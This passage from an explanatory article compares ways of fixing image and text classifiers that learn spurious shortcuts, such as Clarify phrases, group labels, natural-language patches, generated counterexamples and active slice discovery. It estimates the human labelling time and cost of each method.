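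The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Students were asked to mark words that "seem irrelevant or non-causal", which is open to interpretation for a concept such as "blackness". The prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo was more exact, defining an unwanted concept as one that isn't a physical part of the object and giving background scenery, the known flaw in Waterbirds, as an example.

The students and the language model had an easier job than Clarify's annotators. Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately included misleading concepts in the word lists, so nobody had to discover the background by looking through errors. The study is good evidence that a language model can sort a list of candidate concepts for familiar objects, but it didn't test whether a model can notice a feature that is missing from the list.

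Marking concepts also brought only a modest gain over Learning from Failure, a method that needs no feedback and uses the course of training to estimate which images go against a shortcut. With PIP-Net, Learning from Failure reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Results with the students' marks were 4.0 and 1.3 points higher, but both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the students' results.

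### What each route costs

The user study's 2.7 minutes covers everything a participant did on one dataset, which usually included several phrases. For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chang, Yang and Igarashi in which annotators took 4.4 minutes to carefully label 100 handwritten digits and 10.2 minutes for 100 cursive Japanese characters. That is 2.6 to 6.1 seconds per image. The table applies these rates to the group labels that other methods need.

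| Human work | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases for one class | 2.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Group labels for a balanced DFR set | 24–56 minutes | 2.5–5.8 hours |
| Group labels for one class of the training set | 49 minutes–1.9 hours | 18–41 hours |
| Group labels for the whole training set | 3.5–8.2 hours | 119–277 hours |

The rates are only a rough guide, because judging whether a background is land or water may be quicker than reading a Japanese character, but an unclear photograph may take longer.

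The DFR row assumes that an annotator labels validation images until every group is as large as the rarest one, which takes about 550 images for Waterbirds and 3,430 for CelebA. This is unusually easy for Waterbirds because half of each type of bird in the validation set is on the "wrong" background. In a collection with the same mix as the training set, finding 133 waterbirds on land and 133 landbirds on water would take about 5,300 labels, more than labeling the entire training set. A smaller balanced set would need fewer labels but leave less data for training the new layer.

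For a single dataset, having a person write a phrase costs about as much as using a language model. LADDER's GPT-4o bill was $2.51 for six datasets, an average of 42 cents each. The person's 2.7 minutes cost 54 cents at an assumed wage of $12 an hour. At that wage, group labels would cost $42 to $98 for the Waterbirds training set and about $1,400 to $3,300 for CelebA.

The difference between people and pipelines grows with the number of classes. Going through the 100 preselected ImageNet classes at the user study's pace would take four and a half hours. That work produced 31 phrases, so each would have taken almost nine minutes. Labelling the roughly 40,000 training images of those 31 classes by group would take 30 to 69 hours, and someone would first have to know which attribute to label.

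People and pipelines both need validation images with class labels to find the classifier's errors. Labelling these images from scratch at the same rates would take one to two hours for the 1,199 in Waterbirds and 15 to 34 hours for the 19,867 in CelebA. Most classifier owners can instead set aside some images they have already labelled, but they then can't use those images for training.

Someone also has to check the descriptions. Looking through 80 images for each one, as Johnson and colleagues did, would take 3.5 to 8 minutes at these rates, so checking a description can take longer than writing it.

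A pipeline that proposes many descriptions can require more human work than it saves. In the GH-ESD benchmark, looking at ten images from each proposed slice would take 27 to 62 hours for HiBug2's 3,666 slices and 45 minutes to 1.7 hours for GH-ESD's 102. Each false proposal adds to this review time, even when software produces it almost for free.

### Other kinds of feedback

**Written rules for text classifiers.** Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, had developers correct a language model with sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Clarify's phrase only says where the classifier fails, but a patch also says what the right answer is. One part of the model estimates the probability g that the patch's condition holds for a text x, and another part works out a new prediction I from the patch's second half.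 The model then mixes this with its original prediction f:

$$\text{prediction}=g\cdot I(x)+(1-g)\cdot f(x)$$

The developer doesn't have to retrain the model after writing a patch and can delete the patch at any time. But before the developer writes any patches, the model needs a round of training on artificial examples of the kinds of patches that developers are likely to write.

Murty and colleagues wrote the patches after reading 10 to 20 errors. Two patches raised accuracy on restaurant reviews that mention stars from 93.1% to 94.5%, and a few others raised accuracy on reviews containing slang from 89.1% to 93.2%. For detecting whether two people in a text were married, seven patches raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 65.5 to 72.9.

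Training the original model on labelled examples until it matched the patched one took more than 100 examples for the star reviews and the marriage task, but only 16 for slang. With slang, though, the extra training made the model worse at recognising ordinary uses of the same words, such as "bomb" for a real bomb.

The saving in time may be small. At the rates for digits, labeling 100 examples takes 4 to 10 minutes, and reading 20 errors and writing seven rules could easily take as long. Texts take longer to label than digits, though, and Murty and colleagues didn't time the labeling or the rule writing. The stronger argument for patches is that they left predictions unchanged on about 99% of the reviews they didn't apply to.

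Corrections can also interfere with each other. On the marriage task, six of the seven patches used alone lowered the F1 score below the original model's, because the model applied them to the wrong texts. Together the patches raised it, because the model picks the best-fitting patch for each text and had better ones to choose from.

**Accepting or rejecting altered images.** An annotator who can't describe a fault may still recognise it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The annotator compares the original with the altered picture and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

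If the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier changes its prediction to "not blond", the annotator rejects the new prediction. The software then adds the new picture to the training set with the original label, "blond", and retrains the classifier. This creates images of the rare group, so it can work even when the training set has none, a case where reweighting can't help however good the phrase is.

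Bender and colleagues trained on 1,000 images per dataset in most of their experiments and measured accuracy averaged over the groups, which is more lenient than worst-group accuracy. On CelebA's blond task, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, compared with 77.5% for DFR with group labels. On microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, it rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The classifier had been judging follicles by their size instead of the layers of cells inside them. CLIP would probably struggle to sort images by a phrase describing these features.

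Bender and colleagues got the feedback for these results from a second classifier, which they had trained on data without the misleading correlation. Someone who had such data could train on it directly. They tested a human annotator only on an artificial dataset of grey squares. The person's feedback clearly improved the classifier, but less than the second classifier's feedback did. Random answers reduced the classifier to guessing, which shows that the gain came from the judgements and not from the extra pictures.

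The method takes far more work than writing a phrase. It produces one altered picture per training image in each round, so judging the pictures for 1,000 images would take 44 to 102 minutes per round at the labelling rates above. Bender and colleagues consider it impractical for people to judge thousands of pictures.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that breaks CLIP's internal values down into components, each with a short description and example images. Participants could use a slider to set a component's strength from zero to twice its normal level, and the prediction updated immediately.

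In sessions of about 40 minutes, the eight participants worked on two faults in CLIP. It classified objects based on text that someone had placed over the picture, and it assigned women lower-status jobs than men. All the participants corrected the predictions they worked on, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the first fault and 1.5 for the second. One of them solved the first without recognising what was wrong.

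Both faults were easy to see, and these corrections apply to a single image. Labarta and colleagues didn't retrain CLIP or measure its accuracy on other pictures, and three participants pointed out that a correction to one image may not carry over to others.

The tool could still be useful for checking a phrase. Clarify's annotators could use a slider to turn down a component for men and see whether the classifier then recognises blond men. Seven of the eight participants found the example images useful, while four found the written descriptions confusing. This is a reason to show pictures next to the keywords in any pipeline.

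An annotator, rather than CLIP, could also correct the software's split by confirming one example at a time whether it belongs to a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on online comments. Software chose the comments it was least sure about, was told whether each one belonged to a given slice, and updated its guesses for the others. For the slice of comments that readers had disagreed with, 250 of a possible 12,504 answers were enough to identify members with 85.8% accuracy.

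The answers came from existing labels rather than a live annotator, and the figure is the best result from several set-ups. At the labelling rates above, 250 answers would take 11 to 26 minutes. With Clarify, an annotator could type "forest" and then confirm or correct the images closest to the similarity threshold. This would take much less work than labelling the whole class and would remove some of the wrong matches that dilute the weights, but nobody has measured the gain for images.

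### When to use which

A person working without a pipeline makes most sense when there are only a few classes and anyone who looks can see the errors. When it is unclear whether the classifier should ignore a feature, such as calcifications in a mammogram or shades of blond, a person also has to decide. Enouen and Galhotra add that an expert may want to keep a misleading feature that works well in practice. For specialised images, the person has to be a specialist.

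A pipeline can work alone when there are hundreds of classes of everyday objects, or when a team retrains its classifier too often for anyone to look at the errors each time. It is also the better choice for faults that don't show in the picture, such as the one LADDER found involving how mammogram files encode brightness. The team still needs enough unseen images to test each description, and a wrong correction must be easy to undo. Where a wrong correction could hurt someone, as in medical diagnosis, an expert should check the descriptions before retraining.

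In most other cases, it is probably best for software to propose descriptions and a person to choose among them. Lee and colleagues reach the same view, and their ImageNet study worked this way. The lists above show why this should help, since they included "soldier" and "magnifying glass", which a person could have noticed even though the ranking missed them.

The list of suggestions should include keywords that fit the correct images unusually well, along with those that fit the errors. Annotators could write their own guess before they see the list, so that the suggestions don't limit what they look for.

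Once someone has identified the attribute, labelling it by hand may be worthwhile if the dataset is small. Labelling Waterbirds would take a working day at most, and group DRO with those labels did much better than the average participant's phrase. Labelling CelebA would take three to seven working weeks and bring a smaller gain.
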